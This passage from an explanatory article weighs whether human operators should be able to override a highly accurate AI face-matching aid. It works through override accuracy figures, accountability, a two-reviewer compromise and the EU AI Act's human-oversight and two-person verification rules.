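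In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* accepts that people often worsen a good system's results, but argues against removing them because doing so would be impractical and often unethical, and would limit the team to what the AI can achieve alone. That limit matters when people and the AI are evenly matched, but with a 99.9% accurate aid, removing people would sacrifice almost nothing on ordinary cases.

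The better reasons for keeping a person involved concern unusual cases. The calculation assumes that the aid fails in use as it did in testing, and that its errors don't stand out to an operator. A damaged camera or a new kind of forgery could break both assumptions. Jain and colleagues add that a person and an AI together may be harder to fool deliberately, because an attacker who has found a weakness in one still has to get past the other.

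However, having a person involved does not guarantee against errors. The think tank CNAS (2017) describes how the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003. A mixture of human and machine failures caused these incidents.

Accountability is another reason to let officers override the aid. Someone has to answer for a wrongful arrest, and it would be unfair to blame an officer who had no power to prevent it. An organisation that removes the override has to accept responsibility for the aid's errors and give the people affected a way to challenge them.

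Not all of these arguments require operators to be free to overrule any verdict. Operators can be allowed to stop a system that has started to behave strangely, or to take over when a photograph is unusable, without being allowed to reject a verdict just because two faces look different to them.

A compromise is to let operators overrule the aid only if a second operator agrees after judging the case separately. Suppose the overconfident operator in the earlier examples needed a second operator with the same ability and overconfidence to agree. In 1,000 cases, the team would overrule about 5 correct verdicts instead of 65, and about 40 wrong ones instead of 63, so its accuracy would rise to 93.5%. The real gain would be smaller, because a pair of faces that misleads one person often misleads another.

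### What European law requires

The law may settle part of the question. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to monitor, interpret and override it, and be aware that they may rely on it too much. The article has no matching warning about disuse.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

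The two-person rule does not cover checking a traveller against their own passport, because this is verification rather than remote identification. According to Recital 17, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, such checks are likely to affect people's rights less than remote identification does.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses of this kind, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

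Unlike the compromise described above, the two-person rule requires both people to agree with the aid before anyone acts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 matches are correct, and the reviewers are like the overconfident operator. One reviewer would confirm about 835 correct matches and 37 wrong ones. Two would both confirm about 775 correct ones and 13 wrong ones. Adding the second reviewer prevents about two-thirds of the wrongful actions that would remain with one, but nearly doubles the number of correct matches that go unused. That is a reasonable choice if a wrong match does serious harm, which is the justification given in the Act's recitals, but overconfident reviewers leave more correct matches unused.

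The rule also limits the other procedures. Where it applies, an organisation can't act on an aid's most confident matches without human review, or let a formula override a reviewer who rejects a match. As worded, though, the rule covers only action based on an identification, so it doesn't require two people to confirm that someone is not on the list.
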